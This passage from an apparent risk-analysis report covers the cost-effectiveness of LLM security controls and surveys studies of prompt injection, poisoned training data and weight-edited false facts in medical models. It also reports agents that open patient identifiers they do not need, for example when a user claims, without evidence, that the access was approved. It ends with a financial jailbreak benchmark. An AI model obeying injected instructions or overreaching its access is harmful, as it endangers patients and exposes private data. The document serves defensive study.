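(£192,000 − £16,000) ÷ £25,000 = 7.04

The hospital should now buy the control, even though the assistant and the test results haven't changed. The control breaks even at about 2.8 letters a year (£25,000 ÷ (0.22 × £40,000)). By the earlier calculation from the hospital's mail, the true rate could be about three a year even after a year with no detected letters, so one such year isn't enough to decide whether to buy the control.

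### A study of three controls

In *Quantifying Return on Security Controls in LLM Systems*, Moulton, O'Brien and Hastings (2025) applied the same kind of calculation to tests of a working system. They built a question-answering service around a small version of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Its document store held 100,000 lines of made-up names and US social security numbers. If a stored document was similar enough to the question, the service added it to the prompt. Otherwise, the model answered without one.

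They attacked the service with Garak, an automated testing tool, using its default number of probes for each family and their own probe for leaks of personal data. They ran each family once on the unprotected service and once with each of three controls:

- Attribute-based access control decides from features of the user or request which documents the service may retrieve.
- Redaction uses Microsoft Presidio to remove names and other personal details from documents before the model receives them.
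- NeMo Guardrails checks the finished answer against written rules.

The table shows how many probes succeeded.

| Attack | Probes | No control | Access control | Redaction | Guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak of personal data | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Instructions hidden in retrieved text | 160 | 160 | 18 | 160 | 160 |
| Direct prompt injection | 500 | 500 | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Making the model repeat the attacker's text | 180 | 138 | 146 | 138 | 143 |
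| Prompts written by an attacking model | 25 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Under Laplace's rule, 50 leaks in 50 attempts give a leak probability of 98%, and no leaks in 50 attempts give 1.9%. Moulton and colleagues represented the size of the losses with triangle distributions, which need only a minimum, a most likely value and a maximum. They attribute these values to IBM's 2024 report on the cost of data breaches. In each of 10,000 simulated trials per scenario, the program randomly determined whether the attack succeeded and, if it did, drew a loss from the triangle distribution.

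| Attack | Minimum, most likely and maximum loss | No control | Access control | Redaction | Guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak of personal data | $5,000; $50,000; $500,000 | $181,223 | $3,157 | $3,685 | $180,077 |
| Hidden instructions | $1,000; $20,000; $200,000 | $73,310 | $8,856 | $73,043 | $73,048 |
| Direct injection | $1,000; $10,000; $150,000 | $53,718 | $94 | $53,682 | $53,613 |
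| Repeated text | $100; $1,000; $10,000 | $2,863 | $3,021 | $2,807 | $2,894 |
| Attacking model | $500; $5,000; $100,000 | $2,598 | $3,838 | $1,208 | $2,624 |
| **Total expected loss** | | **$313,712** | **$18,966** | **$134,425** | **$312,256** |
| **Return on control** | | | **9.83** | **5.97** | **0.05** |

Moulton and colleagues gave every control the same annualised cost of $30,000, so that the controls differed only in their effect on losses. They conclude that controlling which information reaches the model can reduce risk greatly, while checking only the final answer may reduce it much less.

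They also plotted loss exceedance curves. For a leak of personal data, the triangle and the success rates imply about a 28% chance of losing more than $250,000 without a control, and a 0.5% chance with access control or redaction.

### What drives the study's returns

The expected losses can be calculated without the simulation. The mean of a triangular distribution is the average of its minimum, most likely and maximum values, which is $185,000 for a leak. Multiplying by 98.1% gives about $181,500, close to the simulated $181,223.

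This check also explains the return on NeMo Guardrails. The guardrails didn't reduce the number of successful probes in any family, and made-to-repeat attacks succeeded slightly more often with them in place. The reported saving of $1,456 is therefore random variation in the simulation, and the return should be about zero instead of 0.05.

The number of probes also affects the expected loss. Access control stopped every leak and every direct injection, but Garak made 50 leak attempts and 500 injection attempts, so Laplace's rule gives a remaining success probability of 1.9% for leaks and 0.2% for injections. If 500 leak attempts had all failed, the expected loss from leaks would have been about $370 instead of $3,157.

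The large return on access control should be treated with more caution. Moulton and colleagues simulated this control by making the personal data unavailable to the service, so the service could hardly have leaked any. A real access policy has to let authorised staff see the data. When the nurse asks for a summary of the letter containing white type, her account can open the patient's record, and the injected instruction uses that same access. The study provides no evidence that access control would stop this attack.

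It is also unclear why making documents unavailable would stop all 500 direct injections. In their results, Moulton and colleagues write that the control denies or rewrites unauthorised requests before they reach the model, but in their method they describe only the missing documents and an otherwise unchanged workflow. Direct injection accounts for 1.78 of the total return of 9.83.

The study's ranking of access control above redaction depends on the two having equal costs, which Moulton and colleagues assumed rather than measured. If redaction cost $15,000 a year, its return would be about 12, higher than that of access control at $30,000.

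The calculation also leaves out attack frequency. The expected loss of $313,712 is for one attempt at each of the five attacks, whereas the $30,000 is a yearly cost, so dividing one by the other assumes one attempt of each kind a year. If each attack came once in ten years, the return would fall to 0.98 for access control and 0.60 for redaction, and neither would pay for itself. At ten attempts of each kind a year, the returns would be about 98 and 60, although this assumes that a tenth leak of the same records costs as much as the first.

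Adding up the losses from the five attacks may also count some losses twice. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) gives an expected-loss formula for scenarios that can't occur together, and warns that overlapping scenarios need separate treatment. The white-type letter would count under both hidden instructions and leaks, just as it could fall under several of OWASP's headings.

The same paper includes the cost of intervening in the total loss, so the hospital should count legitimate messages that its address list blocks. It allows an assessor to set a scenario's remaining risk to zero only if there is a completed argument that a fixed control works. It also notes that removing some attacks can shift attention to the others, so the saving may be smaller than the test of the messaging tool suggests.

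### Breach costs and rare large losses

Estimates of the loss per successful attack often use IBM's figures. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) gives a global average cost of $4.99 million per breach, ten times the largest loss from a leak in Moulton and colleagues' simulation. Moulton and colleagues don't show how they obtained their range of losses from IBM's data. If each leak cost $4.99 million, the return on access control for that attack alone would rise from 5.94 to about 160.

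Neither figure clearly fits the hospital. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) says the sample covers 602 breaches in 17 industries between March 2025 and February 2026. The average cost varies widely within that sample. eSecurity Planet's *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* gives an average of $11.5 million for the United States and lists health care as the most expensive sector. These figures are also for whole breaches, while the letter exposes one patient.

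Some of IBM's AI figures are also easy to misread. IBM (2026) reports an average cost of $6 million for AI-enabled breaches, but most of these involved deepfake impersonation or malware, so they were attacks that used AI rather than attacks on AI systems. More than 20% of the organisations studied reported a breach that targeted AI models or applications, but this can't serve as an attack frequency for the hospital because IBM studied only organisations that had suffered breaches.

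An average can also depend heavily on a few very large losses. The Geneva Association (2026), a research body for the insurance industry, found that the top 10% of cyber loss events in 2024 cost more than $28 million on average, almost five times as much as in 2008. Triangle distributions with a maximum of $500,000 leave out such events.

In the hospital example, suppose that 99 disclosures in 100 cost £40,000 but the other one grows into a £5 million breach:

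average loss per disclosure = 0.99 × £40,000 + 0.01 × £5,000,000 = £89,600

return with two letters a year = 2 × 0.22 × £89,600 ÷ £25,000 = 1.58

The control is now worth buying. With two letters a year and no control, the hospital would expect the £5 million breach about once in two centuries, so it could never check the 1% from its own records. The managers should at least see the large loss as a separate point on the exceedance curve, because they can't judge from the average alone whether the hospital could survive it.

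### Harm that costs the operator little

Nearly all of these figures measure the operator's own costs. The FAIR Institute's framework lists loss categories such as business interruption, extortion, financial fraud and information privacy. Harm to a patient counts toward the total only if it costs the hospital money, for example through compensation or lost business.

A patient whose psychiatric notes leak might lose a job and never find out why. If the patient doesn't sue, the hospital may lose only a few hours of staff time. A school could also pay very little after its tutoring assistant reveals a pupil's disability to classmates. An operator can reduce its expected loss without protecting anyone, for example by adding a contract term that limits its liability.

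Assessors could put a price on harm to patients, but choosing that price is an ethical decision that breach-cost data can't settle. Recording the harm in a separate column of the risk register and enforcing a tolerance there is clearer, and NIST permits this because it allows for several types of harm. In the hospital example, the tolerance was that no patient data leaves without a staff member's approval, and that rule still applies when the return is 0.70.

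### The case for explicit assumptions

*Modelling cyber risk* quotes Rohan Amin, then chief information security officer at JP Morgan, who called attempts to model a bank's expected loss from a particular cyber event "at best, a guess". In the same article, supporters of FAIR reply that the method helps banks prioritise their defences.

Explicit guesses are open to challenge. If the hospital records two letters a year, 24% and £40,000, a colleague who disagrees can replace any of these figures and see whether the decision changes, which isn't possible if the hospital records only "medium risk".

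Reviewers have to examine the figures, and the hospital could check that they do. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes estimating probabilities from historical rates, case studies and expert reviews. To check this process, the researchers gave one cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities to assess, including three they had falsified along with the supporting reasons.

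Stating the assumptions explicitly also lets assessors see which uncertainty matters most. With 11 successes in 48 independent trials, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 37%, roughly a threefold range. If the assessors think there could be anywhere from one letter every two years to twenty a year, that is a fortyfold range, and the return varies from 0.18 to 7.04. Pooled mail records would help narrow the range of returns, but further tests of the assistant would do little.

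Some decisions are the same across the whole range of estimates. If a supplier could provide the same restriction for £1,500 a year, it would break even at one letter every six years, and its return would be 2.9 even at the lowest estimate. The hospital could therefore buy it without first determining the attack frequency. The decision on the £25,000 version depends on whether more than about three letters arrive each year.

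### Cyber insurance in 2025 and 2026

Insurers have a financial incentive to estimate these frequencies and losses accurately, but most of what they have published is policy wording. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* reported in August 2026 that losses caused by AI were hard to price because there was still relatively little claims history for them.

In July 2025, QBE North America (2025) announced insurance cover for two AI risks. The first is LLMjacking, in which criminals use stolen credentials to run up charges on an organisation's rented model. The policy covers the extra fees and the cost of retraining compromised models. The second is fines, penalties and legal costs under AI regulations.

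In April 2026, Life Insurance International summarised a Financial Times report that a QBE policy worth up to $5 million would pay only about $250,000 for LLMjacking. Brokers and lawyers worried that insurers might extend such caps to other AI risks. QBE replied that the changes added protection and that an ordinary cyber incident caused by AI remained fully covered. Beazley had drafted limits on AI-related regulatory losses but had not put them into active policies. In September, it launched an addition to its cyber policy about AI-related attacks, which Insurance Age's *Beazley addresses rise in AI-related cyber threats with new endorsement* (2026) calls a "clarifying endorsement".

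Some other insurers cover AI losses up to the policy's full limit, while one or two cap them at around £250,000, according to a broker quoted in Insurance Business' *Your client’s staff are pasting data into ChatGPT*. A £250,000 cap would cover the hospital's £40,000 disclosure but only a twentieth of the £5 million breach.

Exclusions have developed mainly in general liability insurance, which is separate from cyber cover. The US Insurance Services Office (unrelated to the ISO that publishes ISO 31000) wrote three standard exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, so it could apply to a patient's injury from a false dosage. The Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025) also addresses personal and advertising injury. In *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as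 Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, Jergler (2026) quotes a lawyer who sees more insurers filing to use these forms, though it wasn't yet clear how many would adopt them.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It classifies 17.0% of the 1,430 combinations as explicitly covered, 8.9% as unclear and 6.4% as excluded. The rest didn't apply or had too little public evidence. These percentages come from insurers' public statements, including marketing. Leung and colleagues had no data on which claims insurers paid, and they treat their count of covered threats as an upper bound.

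They also highlight a risk that insurers can't easily spread. Many organisations rent models from the same few providers, so one failure could lead to thousands of claims at once. Insurance depends on most customers not having a loss in the same year. None of the public products they examined covers the combined loss across insurers' customers.

It is hard to say whether the white-type letter would count as an attack under a cyber policy. Most cyber policies require a security event such as unauthorised access, but the assistant sends the record using permissions the hospital gave it. Leung and colleagues give prompt injection as an example of this uncertainty. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an article by the law firm Stewarts, adds that a cyber policy may well pay the victim of an autonomous AI attack, while the organisation operating the AI may struggle to claim for damage the AI does to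 others. Before the hospital records insurance as a treatment for this risk, it should ask the insurer to confirm in writing that an instruction hidden in a letter counts as unauthorised access.

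## Health care

The hospital's assistant summarises letters and books appointments, but health organisations are also trying language models in work that affects treatment more directly, and the possible harm depends on the use. An attacker could make a chatbot that advises patients recommend a dangerous drug or tell someone with chest pain to wait, and no professional would see the answer first. A corrupted record summary could leave out an allergy or expose another patient's details. A model that reads scans could describe a tumour as healthy tissue and delay treatment. Clinical decision support, which is software that suggests diagnoses, tests and drugs to clinicians, could steer a doctor towards a harmful combination of drugs or unnecessary scans.

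Nagaraja and Bahsi gave misdiagnosis the highest score in their hospital attack trees, but they didn't attack a working model. Other researchers have attacked working models, with high success rates. Most of their experiments assume that the attacker has access to the model, and none follow the attack through to a patient's treatment.

### Injected advice in patient conversations

*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, December 2025) tested whether an attacker could make commercial models recommend unsafe treatments. The researchers simulated six-turn conversations with three lightweight models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. The patient described a complaint and, after the model's assessment, asked for a treatment. The model recommended one at turn four. The patient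 then asked whether it was safe, and the model gave follow-up advice at turn six.

In half of the conversations, a program added the attacker's instruction to the request for treatment before the model received it. Some instructions used details of the patient's condition to make a poor recommendation look sensible. For the most dangerous treatments, the instructions included invented meta-analyses or guideline excerpts attributed to reputable sources. Five of the researchers, all board-certified clinicians, agreed on a harm level for each of the 12 scenarios.

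| Harm level | Recommendation the attacker wanted | Successful injections |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Red ginseng for diabetes, high blood pressure or an infection in pregnancy | 27 of 27 |
| High | Red ginseng during cancer treatment or for rectal bleeding; the opioid oxycodone for a severe cough, with or without fever | 33 of 36 |
| Extremely high | Oxycodone for a headache or toothache; the opioid meperidine alongside an antidepressant it reacts with; thalidomide in pregnancy; methotrexate and ginseng in pregnancy | 42 of 45 |

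Each scenario ran three times per model with an injection and three times without, giving 108 conversations of each kind. The models made the unsafe recommendation at turn four in 102 of the 108 injected conversations (94.4%) and in 4 of the 108 controls (3.7%). GPT-4o-mini and Gemini did so in every injected conversation, and Claude did so in 30 of 36. At turn six, after the patient had asked about safety, the manipulated advice remained in 75 of the 108 injected conversations (69.4%). It persisted in 31 of 36 conversations with Gemini, 30 of 36 with GPT-4o-mini and 14 of 36 with Claude.

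The table corrects the paper's success counts, which are swapped between the two harm levels. The paper reports 33 of 36 for extremely high harm and 42 of 45 for high harm, but it lists five extremely harmful scenarios and four high-harm ones. With nine injected conversations per scenario, the totals should be 45 and 36. The six failed attacks confirm this, since Claude refused thalidomide (extremely high harm) three times and resisted oxycodone for cough and flu symptoms (high harm) three times. The success rate for extremely high harm was therefore 93.3%, not the published 91.7%.

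In October 2025, the researchers tried the thalidomide scenario on three flagship models. Code in the simulated patient's browser added hidden instructions to the first message. The attack worked five times out of five on GPT-5 and on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and four times out of five on Claude Sonnet 4.5. No model recommended thalidomide in the control conversations. Five runs per model leave a wide margin of error, and all used one scenario, but they show that the weakness wasn't confined to cheap models. All three companies have since released newer models, so a hospital can't apply these rates to current models.

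These rates all apply only after an attacker has altered the patient's message, for example through a malicious browser extension. The 94.4% is therefore a conditional probability and belongs in the "model complies" factor of the hospital's likelihood calculation. The study has no data on how often attackers alter messages. If they altered one conversation in 10,000, the chance that a given conversation led to unsafe advice through this attack would be 0.0001 × 0.944, or about one in 10,600.

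Even a model that resisted every injection wouldn't protect a patient with a compromised browser, because code that can rewrite what the patient sends can usually rewrite what the patient reads. The attacker could put the thalidomide recommendation on the page without involving the model. Injecting the model has one advantage for the attacker, because the model will go on defending the advice when the patient asks questions.

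Developers can remove a related attack route by building the prompt on their own server. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026) compares two versions of a medical agent workflow. In the original version, the researchers logged in as a user, intercepted their own requests and changed fields that the application then put into the prompt. In the redesigned version, fields from the user's device never enter the prompt, so this attack had nothing to change. This defense works for an application that carries out fixed tasks on stored records, but not for a chatbot, which has to accept whatever the patient types.

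### Hidden text in cancer images

An attacker who supplies an image needs less access than one who controls a patient's browser. Hospitals receive scans from outside providers, sometimes on a disc, much as the clinic receives referral letters. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, collected images of 18 confirmed cancers, three each from CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, skin photographs and microscope slides.

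The researchers asked each model to describe the image, then added an instruction, such as to name the organ but call it healthy. The instruction appeared in the typed prompt, in the image itself, or in another image shown to the model just before it. In some images, the text was so faint or tiny that a person would be unlikely to notice it. The study covered 594 attacks on four models, and the table shows how often each model failed to report the cancer.

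| Model | Missed without an attack | Missed with an injection | Reported attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% | 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% | 67% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% | 51% |

"Attack success rate" has an unusual meaning here. It is roughly the increase in missed cancers, so it excludes tumours that the model would have missed without the attack. If Clusmann and colleagues had counted every missed cancer as a successful attack, GPT-4o's rate would have been 89% instead of 67%.

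Instructions that were hard for people to see were sometimes hard for the model to read too. Faint text lowered the miss rate from 69% to 14% for Claude 3 Opus and from 58% to 33% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but made little difference to GPT-4o or Reka Core. The researchers also tested two defences, a prompt that demanded ethical behaviour and a second copy of the model that looked for malicious content. Neither helped three of the models, but the ethical prompt reduced the rate of successful injections on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8%.

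A 2026 review, *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, classifies the experiment as not mimicking the real world because of "intentional misrepresentation". That is a fair objection to a test of everyday errors, but not to a test of attacks, which misrepresent things on purpose. The high miss rates without an attack are a bigger problem for applying the results. A hospital could hardly let a model that misses 17% to 41% of visible cancers read scans alone, and the experiment doesn't show how often a radiologist using the same model would also miss the tumour.

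### Malicious suppliers and poisoned training data

A hospital also has to trust the company that writes the application's prompt and whoever trained the model. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested what happens if either is malicious. They took 1,200 discharge notes from an American hospital's intensive care units and asked models whether each patient should have a Covid-19 vaccine, which drugs to prescribe and which tests to order.

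For the prompt attack, they added an instruction that users of the application wouldn't see. In the drug task, for example, it told the model to include ibuprofen and warfarin whatever the patient's condition, although taking the two together increases the risk of bleeding. They then used the resulting answers as training examples for the fine-tuning attack, in which the malicious behaviour becomes part of the model. They trained on 1,000 notes and tested on the other 200. The results for GPT-4o were:

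| Recommendation | Unaltered | Malicious prompt | Trained on clean answers | Trained on poisoned answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 vaccine | 88.1% | 6.5% | 99.5% | 20.4% |
| Ibuprofen with warfarin | 1.0% | 61.2% | 0.5% | 60.2% |
| CT scan | 64.2% | 90.0% | 75.0% | 92.0% |
| MRI scan | 29.9% | 93.5% | 45.5% | 97.0% |

Both attacks also changed the behaviour of GPT-4 and the open models. Newer models weren't consistently safer, and Llama 3.3 70B was more susceptible than the Llama 2 models. Unaltered Llama 2 70B recommended the vaccine for only 8.0% of patients, so an attack could lower that rate by at most 8 percentage points, and one lowered it to 0.5%.

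In the prompt attack, unlike the white-type letter, the malicious instruction comes from the application's developer. The model is supposed to follow the developer's instructions, so resistance to injected documents might not help at all. The hospital can protect itself by reading the whole prompt, which Yang and colleagues recommend making visible to users.

A poisoned model is hard to recognise from its scores on medical questions. Yang and colleagues compared clean and poisoned versions of GPT-4o on three standard question sets and found little difference overall. In one of the nine comparisons, the poisoned model scored 61.2% and the clean one 67.7%, a larger gap than standard errors of about 1.5 points would easily explain. But the model poisoned to order unnecessary tests scored slightly higher than the clean one on all three sets. A hospital that receives only the poisoned version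 also has no clean score to compare it with.

They also looked for ways to expose the tampering. Rewording the input before the model received it lowered GPT-4o's attack success rate by an average of 33 percentage points for malicious prompts and 43 for poisoned training. But if the attacker had also trained the model on reworded prompts, rewording lowered the rate by only about 10 points on GPT-4o and not at all on Llama 3.3 70B. When GPT-4 was asked to tell clean answers from malicious ones, its accuracy was below 1%.

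How much training data an attacker needs to poison depends on the aim. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the effect on recommendations for CT scans and X-rays kept growing until about 75% of the training examples were malicious. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study by Alber and colleagues in which medical misinformation in just 0.001% of training tokens made a model more likely to generate harmful medical text. These results are compatible because Alber and colleagues looked for any increase in harmful text, while Yang and colleagues wanted one particular recommendation for nearly every patient.

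An attacker who has a model's files can plant false medical facts in it without needing training data. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes how researchers did this by changing 1.1% of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. They tested 1,025 false biomedical facts, and the model performed about as well as before on other biomedical tasks.

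For a hospital that already uses a model, poisoned training data may be a less urgent risk than prompt injection through retrieved documents. According to *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a 2026 framework for managing clinical models, such injection is often the more pressing risk for tools that search records or act on them.

### Grading the harm from a poisoned guideline

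A count of successful attacks gives an odd citation the same weight as a fatal dose, so *MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) grades the harm in each response from 0 to 4. The benchmark has 9,697 cases, but most are harmless or borderline questions and only 1,226 contain attacks. The attacks include direct injections and indirect ones placed in documents such as a false guideline update.

The study covered 13 open models, all older than the current generation. The table shows the share of attacks that led to moderate or worse harm (grade 2 and above) and to severe harm (grade 3 and above) for four of the larger models. MedGemma and Meditron have extra medical training.

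| Model | Direct: moderate or worse | Direct: severe | Indirect: moderate or worse | Indirect: severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 77.6% | 65.7% | 53.1% | 7.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.0% | 86.6% | 59.4% | 37.5% |
| MedGemma 27B | 74.6% | 67.2% | 56.2% | 26.6% |
| Meditron 70B | 97.0% | 94.0% | 81.2% | 53.1% |

Under indirect attack, Qwen and Llama had similar results on the broader measure, but severe harm was almost five times as common with Llama. A hospital choosing between them would therefore need the separate grades. Medical training didn't reliably help, and Meditron did worse than both general models.

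These percentages are based on fewer cases than the size of the benchmark suggests. The reported rates and the total number of judgments imply that each model faced 67 direct and 64 indirect attacks, so Qwen's 7.8% is five responses. The rates may also be too high, because 27.2% of the judge model's 8,515 judgments were invalid or unreadable, and Lee, Jang and Choi counted all of those as unsafe. The resulting error can't be the same for every model, because one smaller Qwen model had only one severe result in 64 indirect attacks.

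Two medical experts also graded 300 responses without knowing which model had produced them. They agreed with each other 97.3% of the time on whether the harm was severe. Agreement across the whole scale was weaker, with a kappa of 0.62 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The line between severe and lesser harm is therefore fairly clear to clinicians, but this check did not compare the experts with the judge. Two alternative judge models agreed with the main judge on severe harm from indirect attacks only 75.0% and 78.5% of the time.

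As in the *JAMA Network Open* study, the indirect rates apply only when the model has already received a poisoned document, because every test includes at least one.

### Agents that open more than they need

Agents that can open patient records raise a privacy problem that doesn't show up in their answers. Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026), in *Accessed, never disclosed*, gave five models clinical tasks that required no names or other identifiers, and a tool that returned those identifiers. Each of the 100 made-up patient records had a unique marker that would show whether an identifier reached the final answer. Across 374,000 trials, they varied how strictly the system prompt restricted the tool and how the user asked for help.

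Claude Opus 4.8 never opened identifiers unnecessarily. GPT-5.5 did so in 20.9% of trials under the weakest restriction, in 0.5% under the next, and in none under the two strictest. DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-OSS-120b and Qwen3.6-Plus did so in 13.8% to 96.9% of trials under the weakest restriction and in 1.3% to 6.7% under the strictest. Even then, between 48% and 93% of these three models' calls to the tool left no marker in the answer, so a filter that checks only answers would miss them.

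The most effective way to get past the restrictions was to claim, without evidence, that someone had approved the access. With some restriction in place, this claim led the same three models to open identifiers in 43% to 76% of trials, compared with 0.3% to 1.3% for a plain request. The claim came from the user, and the study didn't test whether it would also work in a referral letter. The hospital could easily add that to its own tests.

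The researchers also tested checks on each of DeepSeek's proposed calls before the tool ran. With DeepSeek as its own checker, silent access fell from 3.72% of trials to about 0.02%, and with Claude Opus 4.8 as the checker it fell to zero. DeepSeek wrongly blocked 1.3% of the calls that tasks required, and Claude blocked 0.6%. These are best-case figures, because the checkers received the same definition of necessity used to label the tasks. A fixed rule based on the type of task made no mistakes, so a hospital that knows in advance which jobs need identifiers doesn't need a second model. The hospital also has to test whether a model skips necessary calls, because under one of the stricter prompts Claude Opus 4.8 failed to make 15.4% of the calls its tasks needed.

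### Advice to health systems

Goh and colleagues combine published security research into a checklist for health systems and name who should carry out each item. They divide the checklist into steps for before and after deployment, with advice for the launch at the end of the first part.

| Stage | Action | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | Record where the training data came from and every change to the model | Developers |
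| | Verify those records and test the model for backdoors | Hospital IT security |
| | Test unsafe medical requests and clinical reasoning, including local cases | Clinical governance committee |
| At launch | Start with one narrow use, and list the data and actions it involves and how it could fail | Clinical governance and IT security |
| In use | Screen all incoming text, including notes and imported documents, and filter the answers | Developers |
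| | Verify users' identities, limit how many requests they can send, and keep logs | Hospital IT security |
| | Give the model only the permissions that its task needs | Developers and clinical governance |
| | Approve changes to records and referrals before they happen | Clinicians |
| | Repeat attack tests as new methods appear | IT security and clinical governance |

The clear division of work helps a hospital that rents its model know which documentation to demand from the vendor. Goh and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet validated the framework in a working health system.

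Goh and colleagues argue that a poisoned model is easier to detect with long reasoning tasks than with exam questions. Yang and colleagues' results give some reason for doubt, because their poisoned models produced plausible medical reasons for harmful recommendations. Goh and colleagues cite research from Anthropic in which backdoors survived the usual safety training, so retraining isn't a dependable way to repair a suspect model. They also suggest limiting requests by internet address, which could cause trouble in a hospital where many staff share one. Limiting requests by account would avoid that.

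The checklist covers systems that the hospital has approved, but staff may use others. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications* warns about clinicians who paste patient information into consumer chatbots. It recommends giving clinicians an approved tool with access controls and using contracts to govern how vendors handle patient data.

### What the rules cover

The main American privacy law for health care, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), has a "minimum necessary" standard. Lee, Banerjee and Lee explain that it generally requires organisations to limit the use and disclosure of health information to what is necessary for the purpose. But it exempts treatment, and hospitals apply it by giving each role certain access instead of reviewing every request. An agent that accesses a name it doesn't need while helping with treatment may therefore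 comply. The researchers present their test of each call as a stricter rule that a hospital could choose to adopt.

Lee, Jun and colleagues argue that the medical device rules of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its European counterparts concentrate on bias and normal operation, and that neither set of rules requires red teaming or resistance to deliberate attacks. They cite no specific provisions, and the claim is too broad for Europe, where the AI Act adopted in 2024 includes requirements on data poisoning and manipulated inputs for high-risk systems. They are right, however, that tests under normal conditions can miss vulnerabilities to attack.

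Goh and colleagues advise hospitals to comply with HIPAA, Europe's General Data Protection Regulation and any applicable device rules. A hospital's lawyers would have to work out which rules apply, since they can differ between an assistant that books appointments and one that recommends drugs.

### Between the answer and the patient

None of these experiments shows an attack harming a patient in a real clinic. Lee, Jun and colleagues list the lack of clinician oversight among their study's limitations, and the harm grades in *MPIB* apply to text, not patient outcomes. *The Model Knows Better* (2026), on defences for groups of medical agents, describes the systems it studied as research prototypes. In a clinic, a doctor, a pharmacist and prescribing software may each catch a harmful answer before it affects the patient, but how much they would help depends on the attack.

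Drug recommendations face the most checks. A pregnant patient who believes a chatbot's advice about thalidomide still needs a prescription and a pharmacy to supply the drug. A doctor who accepts a suggestion to combine ibuprofen and warfarin may get a warning from the prescribing software. Red ginseng needs no prescription, and the injected advice to take it succeeded in all 45 conversations and persisted in 41. Recommendations that the clinicians graded as less harmful could therefore reach patients more often than those graded worst.

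A missed tumour passes through fewer checks than a wrong prescription, which a pharmacist can question. The patient depends on someone else examining the image independently. Unnecessary scans are also hard to catch, because each one may seem justified. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), a system for attacking agents in simulated workplaces, found that medical agents lacked reliable safeguards against running up costs when each action looked clinically reasonable. When an agent opens patient identifiers it doesn't need, the access log may be the only evidence.

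Suppose a doctor misses 20% of unsafe drug recommendations and a pharmacist misses 25% of those that get past the doctor. With the 94.4% success rate, an altered request would lead to an unsafe prescription 0.944 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 4.7% of the time. The two human error rates are invented because none of these studies measured them. The hospital couldn't just use error rates from ordinary prescribing either, because an injected answer can include a convincing reason and a fabricated guideline, and the same guideline might persuade both the doctor and the pharmacist.

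The hospital could measure those rates itself by mixing manipulated answers about dummy patients into a simulated shift, leaving the usual prescribing software on, and counting how many unsafe orders get through. It would need to tell staff that the exercise was taking place, but not which answers were false, and keep the workload realistic.

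## Banking, investment and insurance

A bank could set up an assistant much like the hospital's, with access to accounts and payments instead of patient records. An outsider or a dishonest customer might make it leak account data or move money, for example by hiding an instruction in an invoice that somebody asks the assistant to pay. A bank also has to think about users who want help with financial crimes such as laundering money or manipulating a share price.

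Hostile invoices and advice on money laundering need different tests. Whether a hostile invoice succeeds depends on the assistant's tools and on the checks in the bank's payment software. An assistant needs no tools to give advice on money laundering, but a regulator might still hold the bank responsible for it. Most published security benchmarks for finance test whether models help with crime.

### FinRedTeamBench

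The most detailed of these benchmarks is FinRedTeamBench, which Dimino, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) introduced in *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services*. It has 989 prompts in 34 subcategories, including insider trading, tax evasion, insurance fraud and attacks on cryptocurrency systems. Financial experts wrote the first prompts and used a language model to produce more. Some subcategories cover attacks on financial firms, such as taking over customers' accounts, but the benchmark measures only whether the model explains how to carry them out.

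Three judge models read each answer, along with any reasoning that preceded it. Each judge labels the answer a refusal, a safe alternative (a refusal with lawful general guidance) or a harmful disclosure. An attack succeeds if at least two judges choose harmful disclosure. If it fails, another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, receives the answer and the judges' reasons and writes a new prompt. The conversation ends at the first success or after five turns.

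Dimino and colleagues tested nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The table gives the results at temperature 0, along with the Risk-Adjusted Harm Score, where higher is better.

| Model | Success, one turn | Success within five turns | Score, one turn | Score, five turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B | 53.3% | 95.9% | −0.211 | −0.266 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 59.4% | 80.1% | −0.248 | −0.271 |
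| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 79.1% | 98.9% | −0.266 | −0.304 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 85.9% | 98.3% | −0.298 | −0.321 |
| Qwen3-8B | 86.7% | 98.9% | −0.324 | −0.341 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 87.4% | 98.6% | −0.318 | −0.338 |
| domyn-small-9B | 87.9% | 98.3% | −0.301 | −0.329 |
| Qwen3-32B | 88.5% | 99.5% | −0.309 | −0.338 |
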